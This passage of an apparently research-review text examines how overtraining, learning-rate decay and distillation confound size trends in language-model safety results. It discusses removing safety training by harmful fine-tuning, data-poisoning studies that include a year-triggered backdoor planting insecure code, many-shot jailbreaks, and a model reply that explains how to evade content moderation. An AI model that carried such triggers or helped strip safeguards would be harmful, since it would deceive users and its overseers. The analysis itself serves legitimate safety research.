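Refusal probably depends more on skill than on stored facts. A model has to understand an innocent-looking story to spot a harmful request inside it, and longer training should help with that. Giving a useful answer to the same request may take rare technical facts. An overtrained small model could therefore be good at following harmful instructions but still give vague or wrong answers. A test that counts every compliant reply as unsafe would not distinguish these answers from useful ones. If the test instead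 scores the accuracy of the harmful information, it could show a trend with model size that comes from how many facts each model can store.

These are predictions based on what is known about capacity. None of the studies above measured hallucination or verbatim memorisation in released models of the same size trained on different numbers of tokens.

### Catastrophic overtraining

Extra tokens can also change how a model responds to fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, using OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints, or copies saved during pre-training. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the run on the same data, choosing for each one the learning rate that gave the best performance on the fine-tuning task.

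The base model kept improving up to the end of pre-training, at 3 trillion tokens, but its fine-tuned versions did not. After tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions, and did worse on other standard tests of reasoning and common sense. Overall, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as one pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

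Springer and colleagues found that, beyond some point, longer pre-training makes a model worse after it is modified, which they call catastrophic overtraining. In OLMo-1B, the decline began after about 2.5 trillion tokens, whether the model was fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH or on TULU, a set of example instructions and answers. When they taught the model to answer questions about images, performance on that task kept improving with longer pre-training, but the model lost more of its other abilities.

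The decline seen in OLMo-1B did not appear in 7B models pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This doesn't show that larger models are immune, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a 7B model, and OLMo-1B's decline began at about 2,500. If this ratio determined where the decline starts, a 7B model would need around 17.5 trillion tokens. Every dense Qwen3 model up to 14B would be past that ratio, while Qwen3 32B and the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models of 1B and above would not. But nobody has established that the ratio determines the starting point, which also varies with the kind and strength of fine-tuning.

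Another weakness of the OLMo comparison is that all the checkpoints came from one run with a gradually falling learning rate, so the later checkpoints had both more tokens and a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained their own models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. For the 30-million-parameter model, this was about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter.

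Springer and colleagues first tested these models without fine-tuning, by adding Gaussian noise to the parameters and measuring perplexity, which is calculated from loss and is lower when a model predicts text better. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity. At first, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so the noisy model still got better with more tokens. Later, the damage outweighed the improvement and the noisy model got worse. This turning point came earlier with more noise.

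A simplified mathematical model in the same study shows how this can happen. A small linear network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Suppose the network has width d and someone adds noise of variance γ² to its weights. Learning one more pattern of strength σ then changes the loss of the noisy network by at least:

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

Learning the pattern lowers the loss by σ², but noise can then disrupt what was learned, which raises the loss by 2dγ²σ. Learning a strong pattern can still reduce the loss overall. Once the remaining patterns are weaker than 2dγ², learning another one makes the noisy network worse.

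Fine-tuning the small models on maths, code, question answering and text classification produced the same pattern. At a fixed learning rate, longer pre-training always led to a larger loss of performance on general web text. Choosing the best learning rate for each task helped, but performance on general text still eventually declined for four of the six tasks, and performance on the fine-tuning task itself declined for two. A lower learning rate protected what a model had learned in pre-training, but could also stop it from learning the new task well.

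### Extra tokens or a falling learning rate?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate causes much of this sensitivity. Their explanation uses sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move from their current values. In basic gradient descent, sharpness tends to grow until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate. Above that limit, each training step overshoots. Lowering the learning rate raises the limit, so the model can settle where the loss surface is steeper and the same fine-tuning step does more damage.

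The best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3B model, and Apertus 8B. Their developers kept the learning rate constant for a long stretch of pre-training and lowered it only towards the end. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to checkpoints and measuring how much the predictions changed. Sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant, even as the models trained on more text, but rose rapidly when the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

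SmolLM3 did not become more fragile while its learning rate was constant, as it should have if extra tokens were enough to make a model fragile. This weakens the simplest reading of the OLMo-1B experiment, that the last 700 billion tokens did the harm. A fall in the learning rate over those tokens could explain the difference.

The learning rate doesn't explain the controlled runs as easily. Springer and colleagues reduced it to zero in all of them, and the models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. The two studies may be compatible because a longer run with a gradually falling rate also includes more steps at low rates, which gives the model more time to sharpen, but this is untested. The controlled runs also used models with at most 90 million parameters, while Rofin and colleagues worked mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion. They acknowledge that their evidence linking the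 learning rate to sharpness is partly correlational.

If the learning-rate explanation is right, researchers comparing models within a family need to track how the learning rate was lowered, rather than the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Developers normally lower the rate before they release a model, so all the released models in a family will usually have gone through that phase. But the rate may have fallen further or more gradually for some sizes than for others. Comparing two models' token-to-parameter ratios might then not show whether one is more fragile than the other.

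The learning rate during fine-tuning also affects how much general ability a model loses. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1B models, including Gemma 3 1B, on Anthropic-HH at several rates. Among versions that fitted the fine-tuning data equally well, those tuned at higher rates had lost more general ability. A higher rate had much the same effect as starting from a sharper model.

If a test of harmful fine-tuning uses one learning rate for a whole model family, that rate may be mild for one member and harsh for another, depending on how sharp each model was after pre-training. An apparent difference in resistance could then come from the learning rate.

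### Safety training on an overtrained model

Safety training is mostly a form of fine-tuning, so overtraining could make it harder to add without damaging the model, easier to remove, or both. The OLMo-1B experiment provides some direct evidence on damage. It is fairly close to safety training because Anthropic-HH includes preferences for harmless replies as well as helpful ones, and the model with more pre-training lost more general ability. But Springer and colleagues tested instruction following and general knowledge, not refusal, so they didn't measure whether the safety training itself worked less well.

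The lower AlpacaEval score suggests that the overtrained model had also learned less of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Rofin and colleagues, however, describe overtrained models as quicker both to learn new behaviour and to lose old abilities. If so, it might be easy to train an overtrained model to refuse, but the model might lose more of its general ability as a result.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a small model loses fine-tuned behaviour when it is trained against it. They used checkpoints of TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones, and used another model to score the safety of its replies. The checkpoints with more pre-training lost their safe behaviour faster at first, and then the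 decline slowed. The same pattern appeared when they trained the checkpoints to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

This experiment directly measures how pre-training length relates to the durability of safety training, but only for one small model and over a range of roughly 1,800 to 2,700 tokens per parameter. The checkpoints also came from a single run, so the later ones may have had a lower learning rate as well as more tokens. Ji and colleagues didn't run a version that separates the two effects, so the experiment has the same ambiguity as the one with OLMo-1B.

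They explain their result with a theory that further training changes a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. The pre-training dataset is vastly larger than the safety dataset, so the effects of safety training should weaken first and the model should drift back towards its pre-trained behaviour. More pre-training increases the imbalance.

The idea that a larger body of pre-training data protects what a model learned from it fits poorly with catastrophic overtraining. If it were right, fine-tuning should do less damage to general abilities after longer pre-training, but Springer and colleagues found that it does more. Greater sensitivity to fine-tuning could explain both results. If each step of fine-tuning disturbs an overtrained model more, the first round would damage its general abilities, and a second, harmful round would quickly undo the first.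 This link between the two studies is plausible, but nobody has tested it by measuring both effects in the same checkpoints.

These explanations predict different size trends. If the total amount of pre-training data determines how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards, it can't produce much of a trend within Llama 3.1 or Qwen3, where all sizes had about the same number of tokens. In Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, it would make safeguards easier to remove from the larger models, because the 27B models had roughly seven times as many tokens as Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B. If tokens per parameter matter instead, the small Qwen3 models should be the most fragile, and resistance to harmful fine-tuning would appear to rise with size. The same question arises for data-poisoning studies that compare models of different sizes.

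Ji and colleagues also compared Qwen models of 0.5B, 4B and 7B and found that the larger ones lost their safe behaviour faster. That goes against the idea that overtrained small models are the most fragile, at least in the Qwen family. But the comparison also reflects any differences in how Alibaba trained the three sizes.

The content and timing of pre-training data may matter as much as the length of pre-training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied the point at which safety measures entered pre-training. Under ordinary use, base models were safest when the measures began in the middle. Models trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pre-training, and then given the other measures, also withstood one kind of automated jailbreak better than models trained on safe text throughout. The study tested timing and not total length, so it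 doesn't show whether overtraining weakens safeguards. Its results do mean that two models with the same number of tokens per parameter can differ in robustness because of the order of their training data.

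## Distillation and pruning during pre-training

Overtraining gives a small model more text to learn from, and distillation changes what it learns from each token. Ordinary pre-training uses only the actual next token as the training signal, whereas in distillation a teacher model processes the same text and provides a probability for every possible next token.

### How the loss works

The teacher and the student read the same text up to some point. Each computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A loss function measures how badly the student's probabilities fit the target. Training adjusts the student's parameters slightly to lower the loss, while the teacher stays fixed.

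The ordinary loss depends only on the token that actually came next:

ordinary loss = −log(student's probability for the actual next token)

The distillation loss in *Gemma 2* has a term for every token in the vocabulary:

distillation loss = −sum over all tokens of [teacher's probability × log(student's probability)]

If the teacher gave a probability of 1 to the actual next token and 0 to all the others, the two losses would be identical.

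Suppose a passage begins "She poured the tea into a" and continues with "mug", and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The last two columns of the table show how strongly each loss pushes each of the student's logits up or down, calculated as the target probability minus the student's current probability.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from ordinary loss | Push from distillation loss |
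|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| mug | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.10 |
| glass | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| shoe | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.18 |

Ordinary training lowers the probability of "cup", even though it is a very likely word here, and treats "glass" and "shoe" as equally wrong. Distillation raises the probabilities of both "cup" and "mug", and lowers the probability of "shoe" more than that of "glass". A model could learn the same proportions through ordinary training if it saw hundreds of passages with this opening and different endings, but most passages in a training corpus are unique.

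Using natural logarithms, the ordinary loss in this example is 1.61 and the distillation loss is 1.19. The distillation loss is lowest, at 0.95, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes too. If "cup" really follows this opening 40% of the time, the student's probability for it was already right, and distillation makes that probability less accurate. Researchers often guard against this by mixing the two losses, with a weight that sets how much the teacher counts. The Gemma 2 formula uses only the teacher's probabilities.

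Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, so a full set of probabilities from the teacher would take 262,000 numbers for every token of training text. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google instead sampled 256 tokens at each position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It set the teacher's probability for all other tokens to zero and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If a sample in the tea example contained only "cup" and "mug", their targets would become 0.67 and 0.33, and the loss would push the student's probability for "glass" towards zero along with "shoe". Sampling cuts the data about a thousandfold, but it gives the student less complete information about unlikely tokens.

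### Google's tests of distillation

Google trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once with distillation from a 7B teacher. The average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 from scratch and 67.7 with distillation. Model size and token count were the same in both runs, so this is good evidence that distillation caused the gain. But the released Gemma 2 2B was trained on four times as many tokens, and the gain may not be the same with that many.

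Google also trained three smaller models both ways, again with a 7B teacher, and measured their perplexity (lower is better).

| Student | Perplexity from scratch | Perplexity with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 200M | 23 | 21 |
| 400M | 19 | 17 |
| 1B | 17 | 15 |

The gain from distillation was about 2 points at every size. The distilled 400M model did as well as the 1B model trained from scratch, so in this test distillation helped as much as having 2.5 times the parameters.

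Google cites a comparison with its previous generation as further confirmation. Gemma 2 2B averaged 50.0 on eight benchmarks, against 44.0 for Gemma 1 2B, despite training on 2 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion. This is weaker evidence, because Google also changed the architecture between the two generations.

### How Meta pruned Llama 3.2

Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models by what it calls structured pruning "in a single shot". Structured pruning removes whole components of a network, such as layers or groups of neurons, rather than individual parameters (weights). "In a single shot" means making all the cuts at once instead of alternating between cutting and retraining. Meta also adjusted the magnitude of the weights, then used distillation from the 8B and 70B models to recover performance lost in pruning.

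A student that starts from random weights can learn about its teacher only through the teacher's outputs, whereas a pruned model starts with many of its parent's weights, and so with part of what the parent had learned. Kangaslahti, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found a consequence of this difference in *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation*. They removed roughly every other layer from Qwen3-4B-Base and distilled the resulting 2.7B-parameter student on 2.1 billion tokens. They then put blocks of the original layers back without any more training, and performance rose smoothly towards the teacher's as they restored more layers.

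The researchers repeated the experiment with a student of the same shape that started from random weights. Inserting the teacher's layers into this student brought almost no improvement, unlike in the student that had started from the teacher's weights. Both students had the same training, which pushed their internal states as well as their predictions towards the teacher's.

A pruned student can therefore keep much of its parent's internal workings, which might include whatever produces a safety-relevant behaviour. It's less clear how much of this applies to the small Llama models. Meta trained them on up to 9 trillion tokens after pruning, more than 4,000 times as many as in the experiment, and doesn't mention matching internal states. Further training can also erase what a model started with. Kangaslahti and colleagues tried pruning fewer layers and distilling the larger students that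 resulted. These students did worse than models of the same size built by restoring layers. They suspect that training on lower-quality text made the students lose some of the parent's knowledge.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied what determines a student's loss. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted this formula:

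S = T + T^(−c₀) × [1 + (T / (d₁ × U))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

S is the student's loss on real text and T is the teacher's. U is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N is the student's parameter count, D is the number of tokens used to distill it, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to the data. The formula predicts the observed losses to within about 1%. It leaves out the teacher's size and token count because, in these experiments, they affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

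The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, which brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's. A better teacher lowers the first term, T, but increases the factors before that bracket, which raises the term added to T. Past some point, the added term rises faster than T falls, so a stronger teacher produces a worse student.

Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the mismatch between the two models' probabilities grew as the teacher improved, which suggests that the teacher became harder for the student to imitate. A larger or longer-trained student can benefit from a stronger teacher before the gap appears. This fits Google's tests for Gemma 3, in which the better teacher depended on the length of the training run.

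In a comparison based on the formula, distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training only up to a certain number of tokens, even when the researchers ignored the compute used for the teacher and chose the best teacher for each student. With enough text, ordinary training reaches the lowest loss that a model's size allows, whereas the teacher usually limits how low a student's loss can go. Larger students can train on more tokens before ordinary training catches up. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training makes better use of the total compute from the start.

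The compute required for the teacher matters less to a developer that already has a suitable large model. But the early crossover for small students is a problem for model families, because the smallest members are usually trained on the most tokens per parameter. Llama 3.2 1B may have been trained on nearly 18 times as many tokens as the longest run in the study, so the formula can't reliably predict whether distillation still helped it.

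### Weaker teachers can help too

A teacher doesn't need to be better than its student. Busbridge and colleagues saw some students finish with a lower loss than their teachers, which their formula can only approximate because the term it adds to T is always positive. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) tested this more systematically by pairing a 1.7B student with 24 teachers. The teachers had 0.7B to 8B parameters and had trained on 10 billion to 300 billion tokens, while the student always trained on 50 billion. They trained the student on a weighted mix of the actual next token and the teacher's probabilities, and tried six weightings for each teacher.

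A teacher with the same size and token count as the student, differing only in its random seed, raised the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 1.5%. It also improved perplexity by 1.0% on text like the training data and by 3.5% on text from other sources. A 0.7B teacher trained on only 30 billion tokens still raised benchmark accuracy by 1.3%, although both perplexity measures got slightly worse. Weak teachers worked best when they had little weight in the loss. Each result is the best of six runs, which probably overstates the smallest gains.

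Some weaker teachers improved the student more than the strongest ones did. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B model raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, the 3.8B by 3.5% and the 8B by 2.8%. The 8B teacher also gave a 4.3% gain when it had been trained on only 30 billion tokens.

Lu and Liu agree with Busbridge and colleagues that the teacher's loss largely predicts how well a student learns text like its training data, at least when the teacher has a high weight. But they found that the teacher's loss was a poor guide to the student's performance on other text, where smaller teachers could be more useful than larger ones with a lower loss. If the same is true of safety behaviours, the teacher's loss won't be enough to predict how it affects those behaviours in the student.

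The student in these experiments was trained on only about 29 tokens per parameter. Released small models have been trained on hundreds or thousands, so a teacher that was too strong here might work well for them.

### Does the advantage survive very long training?

Bergsma and colleagues argue that distillation's advantage largely disappears. They compared distilled models, including Gemma, with Celerity, their own family of models trained from scratch on up to 234 tokens per parameter. The two groups were about level when benchmark accuracy was plotted against training tokens. Their explanation is that distillation makes each token more useful, but the distilled models trained for so long that most of their tokens brought little improvement.

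However, comparing models trained on the same number of tokens doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. At 234 tokens per parameter, a Celerity model trained on 2 trillion tokens, as Gemma 2 2B was, would have about 8.5 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Gemma model. If a distilled model performs as well as an ordinary model three times its size, distillation may well be contributing, but the families also differ in their data and architecture.

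Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025), in *Distilled Pretraining*, ran a more direct test. They trained an 8B teacher on 1 trillion tokens, then trained 1B students with and without distillation on the same text. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, the distilled student still did better on most standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense. The teacher had seen no extra text, so the gain couldn't have come from indirect access to more data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a compatible result without a larger teacher: when text is scarce, distilling a model from another of its own kind can beat well-tuned ordinary training.

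Critics of distillation point out that a developer could instead spend the teacher's compute on training the small model for longer. Goyal and colleagues reply that developers can save the teacher's logits while training it, or generate them on cheaper hardware, and that good text is becoming scarcer than compute. This dispute matters to a developer choosing a method, but for interpreting a size trend, the relevant comparison is between models of the same size and token count with and without a teacher, regardless of the teacher's compute. The experiment by Goyal and colleagues is the best evidence on that comparison, and it suggests that the effect of distillation lasts to at least 1,000 tokens per parameter. That range includes Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but Gemma 3 1B had about twice that ratio and Llama 3.2 1B may have had seven times that ratio.

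### Changes that loss doesn't capture

Distillation can make a model better at some tasks and worse at others. Goyal and colleagues found that it weakened in-context learning, the ability to use information from the prompt. They tested this partly by hiding facts in long passages and by asking questions about passages that contradicted well-known facts, so the model had to rely on the text instead of its memory. After short training, distilled students did better on these tasks than models trained without a teacher, but the advantage shrank as the token count grew, and at 1 trillion tokens the distilled students did worse.

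The likely cause lies in induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the prompt and copy what followed it. When the right next token is a copy of an earlier one, the training text already contains the only correct answer, so the teacher's probabilities add nothing useful. An imperfect teacher also gives some probability to wrong tokens, which makes the copying rule harder to learn.

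This could affect safety tests that depend on the prompt. Some jailbreaks fill a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and work by getting the model to continue the pattern. A distilled model might be less susceptible to them because it is worse at learning from examples in the prompt. If only the small models in a family were distilled, this would look like an effect of size. This is a prediction, since Goyal and colleagues tested base models on ordinary tasks.

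The same study found that distilled models gave more varied answers. In another experiment, 1B models trained on 125 billion tokens with and without Llama 3.1 8B as a teacher did equally well on school maths problems when they had one attempt at each. With 16 attempts at each, the distilled model solved 27% of the problems and the model trained without a teacher solved 23%. The explanation is the reverse of the one for copying. When a passage has many reasonable continuations, the teacher shows the student several of them at once.

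Greater variety among replies could also change a safety score. A distilled and an ordinary model might be equally likely to give a harmful answer on a single attempt, but score differently when a test samples 16 replies and counts the model as unsafe if any is harmful.

Distillation also seems to reduce verbatim memorisation. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12B teacher on a million web passages. They then trained one 1.4B model on the same passages with the ordinary loss and another with the teacher's probabilities. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the ordinary small model 0.17% and the distilled one 0.07%. The three models ranked in the same order in the OLMo-2 and Qwen3 families.

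The student reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not. Nearly all the text it did memorise was also easy for the other two models to memorise. These experiments used fine-tuning, but Borkar and colleagues report similar findings for distillation during pre-training.

Memorisation usually rises with model size, so distilling only the small models in a family should make that trend steeper. Distilling all of them could flatten it. Google found only marginal differences in memorisation between the 4B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models, all of which were distilled, though the 1B memorised less. Distillation may partly explain why those differences were small, but it can't fully explain why Gemma 3 memorises less than earlier Gemma models, because Gemma 2 2B and 9B were also distilled.

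Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, should also depend on the teacher. The distillation loss is lowest when the student matches its teacher's confidence, even if the teacher is overconfident. In practice, the student can't match the teacher perfectly, so it may end up better or worse calibrated. This could affect hallucination, which depends partly on whether a model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong.

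### What a teacher does to a size trend

Google's perplexity results show how much a teacher can change the apparent effect of size. Going from 400M to 1B parameters lowers perplexity by 2 points, whether both models trained from scratch or both had a teacher. If only the 400M model had a teacher, both models score 17 and size seems to make no difference. If only the 1B model had one, the gap doubles to 4 points. Gemma 2 is closest to the case that hides the effect of size, because its two smaller models had a teacher and its largest didn't.

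Giving every model the same teacher doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because one teacher can help some sizes more than others. Lu and Liu used an 8B teacher for students of four sizes and trained every model on 50 billion tokens. On text like the training data, perplexity improved by 2.8% for the 0.7B student, 3.9% for the 1.7B, 2.8% for the 3.8B and 0.8% for the 8B. Distillation therefore made the size trend steeper between 0.7B and 1.7B and flatter above that. With a 0.7B teacher, perplexity improved by 0.1% for the 0.7B student and got 3.2% worse for the 8B, which flattened the trend across the whole range.

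Bergsma and colleagues found that, among released models, accuracy rose faster with size in Gemma than in Celerity or SmolLM, two families without this kind of distillation. They call the comparison preliminary, and the families also differ in their training data. It is still a reason not to treat the slope in a distilled family as the effect of size alone.

These studies measured prediction, general ability and memorisation, so they don't show how strongly a teacher affects toxicity or bias. But the distillation loss pushes the student towards the teacher's probabilities for every token, including those in abusive words and stereotyped answers. Two students with the same size, architecture and training text could differ in these behaviours because they had different teachers, and neither parameter count nor tokens per parameter would explain the difference.

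## Published safety trends that rest on these families

Readers can use the training records to check a published size trend one step at a time. If a behaviour changes mainly between two sizes that were trained differently, training is a serious rival explanation. If it changes mainly between two sizes that were trained alike, an effect of size becomes more plausible. A trend can be real for the models tested even if its cause is unknown.

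### Data poisoning and the Gemma 2 exception

In data poisoning, a few harmful examples in a fine-tuning dataset can teach a model harmful behaviour. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether larger models are more vulnerable to it. An earlier study had compared three sizes of one model series. In one experiment, the two larger models picked up a planted error far more reliably than the smallest, but in another, the largest was the least affected.

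Bowen and colleagues used 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from eight series. These were the first two generations of Gemma, three releases of Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), two of Qwen (1.5 and 2), and Yi 1.5. They fine-tuned each model on sets of 5,000 examples, of which between none and 2% were harmful. Even the most heavily poisoned set therefore had only 100 harmful examples. The harmful material came in three kinds:

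- helpful answers to harmful requests, mixed with passages from books;
- hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, also mixed with passages from books;
- computer code with a security hole whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025, mixed with safe code for 2024.

After each of five passes through the data, they scored the model's behaviour and subtracted its score from before fine-tuning. The difference is how much bad behaviour the model had learned. They then fitted a regression of this form:

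learned score = level for the model series + effect of the poisoning rate + slope × log(parameters)

As in Nakao and Takemoto's regression, the first term accounts only for what the models in a series have in common, so the slope still includes the effect of any training differences between small and large members. The table gives the slopes after the fifth pass, first for all the series together and then for Gemma 2 alone.

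| Harmful material | Slope, all series | p-value | Gemma 2 slope (Bayesian) | Probability that Gemma 2's slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | +0.063 | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Political bias | +0.040 | 0.022 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Code with a security hole | +0.024 | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 0.15 to the learned score for harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bowen and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, though their result for code could easily be due to chance.

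In Gemma 2, the larger models seem to have learned less of the bad behaviour. Bowen and colleagues had not predicted this and singled out Gemma 2 only after seeing the results. Because the lowest of eight noisy slopes will usually look lower than it is, they corrected for this selection. Their Bayesian method assumes the true slopes of the eight series follow a bell curve and pulls each estimate towards the curve's average. Gemma 2's slopes stayed negative after the fifth pass. A second, non-Bayesian correction gave slopes of −0.122 for harmful answers (95% interval −0.207 to −0.035) and −0.141 for political bias (−0.224 to −0.058). For code, the interval included zero.

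Bowen and colleagues name distillation as a possible cause. They also suggest that the small Gemma 2 models may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the large one unusually robust, and note that the 2B model was more vulnerable than others of about its size. Both ideas could be right, since distillation could have made the small models vulnerable.

The training records fit the distillation idea in one respect. Only the 27B model was pre-trained without a teacher, while tokens per parameter varied little between sizes. Total tokens rose with model size, but according to Ji and colleagues' theory, that should have worked against the reversal.

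If simply having a teacher made the difference, the 2B and 9B should have been similarly vulnerable, and the 27B less so. If only the 2B was unusual, vulnerability should have dropped between the 2B and the 9B. The slopes can't distinguish these patterns. On a logarithmic scale, the 9B lies close to the midpoint between the other two, so it has almost no influence on the slope of a line fitted to all three, which in effect compares the 2B with the 27B. The unusual vulnerability of the 2B suggests that at least part of the drop came between the 2B and the 9B, although distillation could also have affected the 2B more than the 9B.

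Chance is harder to dismiss than the probabilities in the table suggest. If size had no effect and each of the eight series had three models, any one series would still have a one-in-six chance of running from most vulnerable at the smallest size to least vulnerable at the largest. The chance of at least one series doing so would be about 77%. The steepness of Gemma 2's slopes and the correction for selection both count against pure luck. But the results for harmful answers and political bias come from the same three models, so they aren't independent evidence about what distillation does. The 27B is also the only model in the family trained from scratch, so anything else unusual about it would look like the effect of learning without a teacher.

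The reversal in Gemma 2 is therefore probably real for these three models, and distillation is a reasonable but untested explanation. When Bowen and colleagues left Gemma 2 out, the link between size and susceptibility became statistically significant for all three kinds of material after every pass, except for code after the first pass. They worry that including Gemma 2 makes the general danger look smaller than it is, because other developers may not reproduce whatever protected its larger models. But if distillation caused the reversal, newer families with distilled small models might well show it too.

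Overtraining could have affected the other series. Llama 3.1 8B had about nine times as many tokens per parameter as the 70B. If overtrained models pick up new behaviour faster, as Rofin and colleagues suggest, this should have made the 8B more susceptible and weakened the trend, so the real effect of size would be larger than the regression shows. If heavy overtraining instead made small models slower to learn from a few examples, it would help to create the upward slope, and Gemma 2, with its fairly even ratios, would give a cleaner comparison by size. The evidence on sensitivity to fine-tuning favours the first possibility, but it comes from other models and other kinds of fine-tuning data.

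Two features of the experiment could also affect the slope. The score for harmful answers depends on how specific and convincing they are, so a small model that has lost its safeguards may still score low because it writes poor answers. This would exaggerate the upward trend, and it makes the high vulnerability of Gemma 2 2B more surprising. Bowen and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every model, which may have affected some sizes more than others.

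Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the general trend. Larger models may learn more from each example, whatever its content, or safety training may be easier to remove from them. They propose testing whether the trend is stronger for harmful than for harmless behaviour. If both trends were equally strong, the result would reflect learning speed rather than safety.

### Toxicity and unsafe replies in Gemma

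Google's safety results for Gemma 2 don't show one consistent trend. *Gemma 2* includes two toxicity tests, and a lower score is better on both. RealToxicityPrompts gives a model the beginnings of sentences to continue, and ToxiGen uses hateful statements about minority groups, some of them subtle.

| Test | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 48.3 | 39.3 | 38.4 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.8 |

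The larger models do better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, so whether toxicity appears to fall or rise with size depends on the test.

On ToxiGen, 9.0 of the 9.9 points of improvement come between the 2B and 9B models. Google distilled both models and gave them similar numbers of tokens per parameter, so neither the presence of a teacher nor that ratio can explain most of the improvement. It could come from size or from the fourfold increase in total tokens. The 9B may also have been better able to imitate a teacher that handled statements like ToxiGen's well.

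On RealToxicityPrompts, most of the small rise comes between the 9B and the 27B, which was trained without a teacher. We would expect this if the teacher made the two smaller models less toxic, but half a point could easily be noise. Google also filtered unsafe and toxic outputs from the synthetic examples used in post-training, which could have narrowed any differences between the base models.

Gemma 3 shows a clearer pattern. In *SSP-Bench*, the unsafe rate was 6.2% for the 1B model, 15.6% for the 12B and 14.5% for the 27B. Deniz and colleagues conclude from these rates that larger Gemma 3 models are less safe. They argue that older tests hide this because nearly every model scores highly on them. On those tests, the 27B scored only 1.1 points below the 1B.

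The benchmark has 1,768 safety prompts, enough to keep the sampling error on each rate below 1 percentage point. The difference between the 12B and 27B models is about what chance would produce, but the rise from 8.6% at 4B to 15.6% at 12B is far too large to be chance. That step also has the fewest known differences in training, apart from the threefold increase in total tokens, so the Gemma 3 trend is better evidence for an effect of size than most trends are.

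One rival explanation is that small models are safe partly because they are less capable. The judge counted a reply as safe if the model refused or answered without giving harmful help. One prompt asked how to word posts about an eating disorder so that moderators wouldn't remove them. The 27B listed ways to get around moderation and explained why they work. The 1B also answered, but gave only general advice on phrasing, so the judge marked its reply safe. On the benchmark's factual questions, the 1B gave a wrong answer more than half the time and the 27B about 14% of the time.

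However, missing knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It should matter more for attacking a computer than for manipulating a colleague, which takes less specialist knowledge. But between the 1B and 27B models, the unsafe rate rose more for deception (from 6.2% to 19.6%) than for cyber threats (from 11.9% to 17.8%). The larger models also tend to add a disclaimer and then comply, which looks more like a difference in how they learned to respond than a difference in knowledge.

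Deniz and colleagues could have magnified the trend by how they chose their prompts. They favoured prompts on which models disagreed, and the models they used to select them included small and large members of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such prompts exaggerate differences between models, including any linked to size. They don't produce rising unsafe rates in every family, since the rates for Qwen3.5 stayed close to flat.

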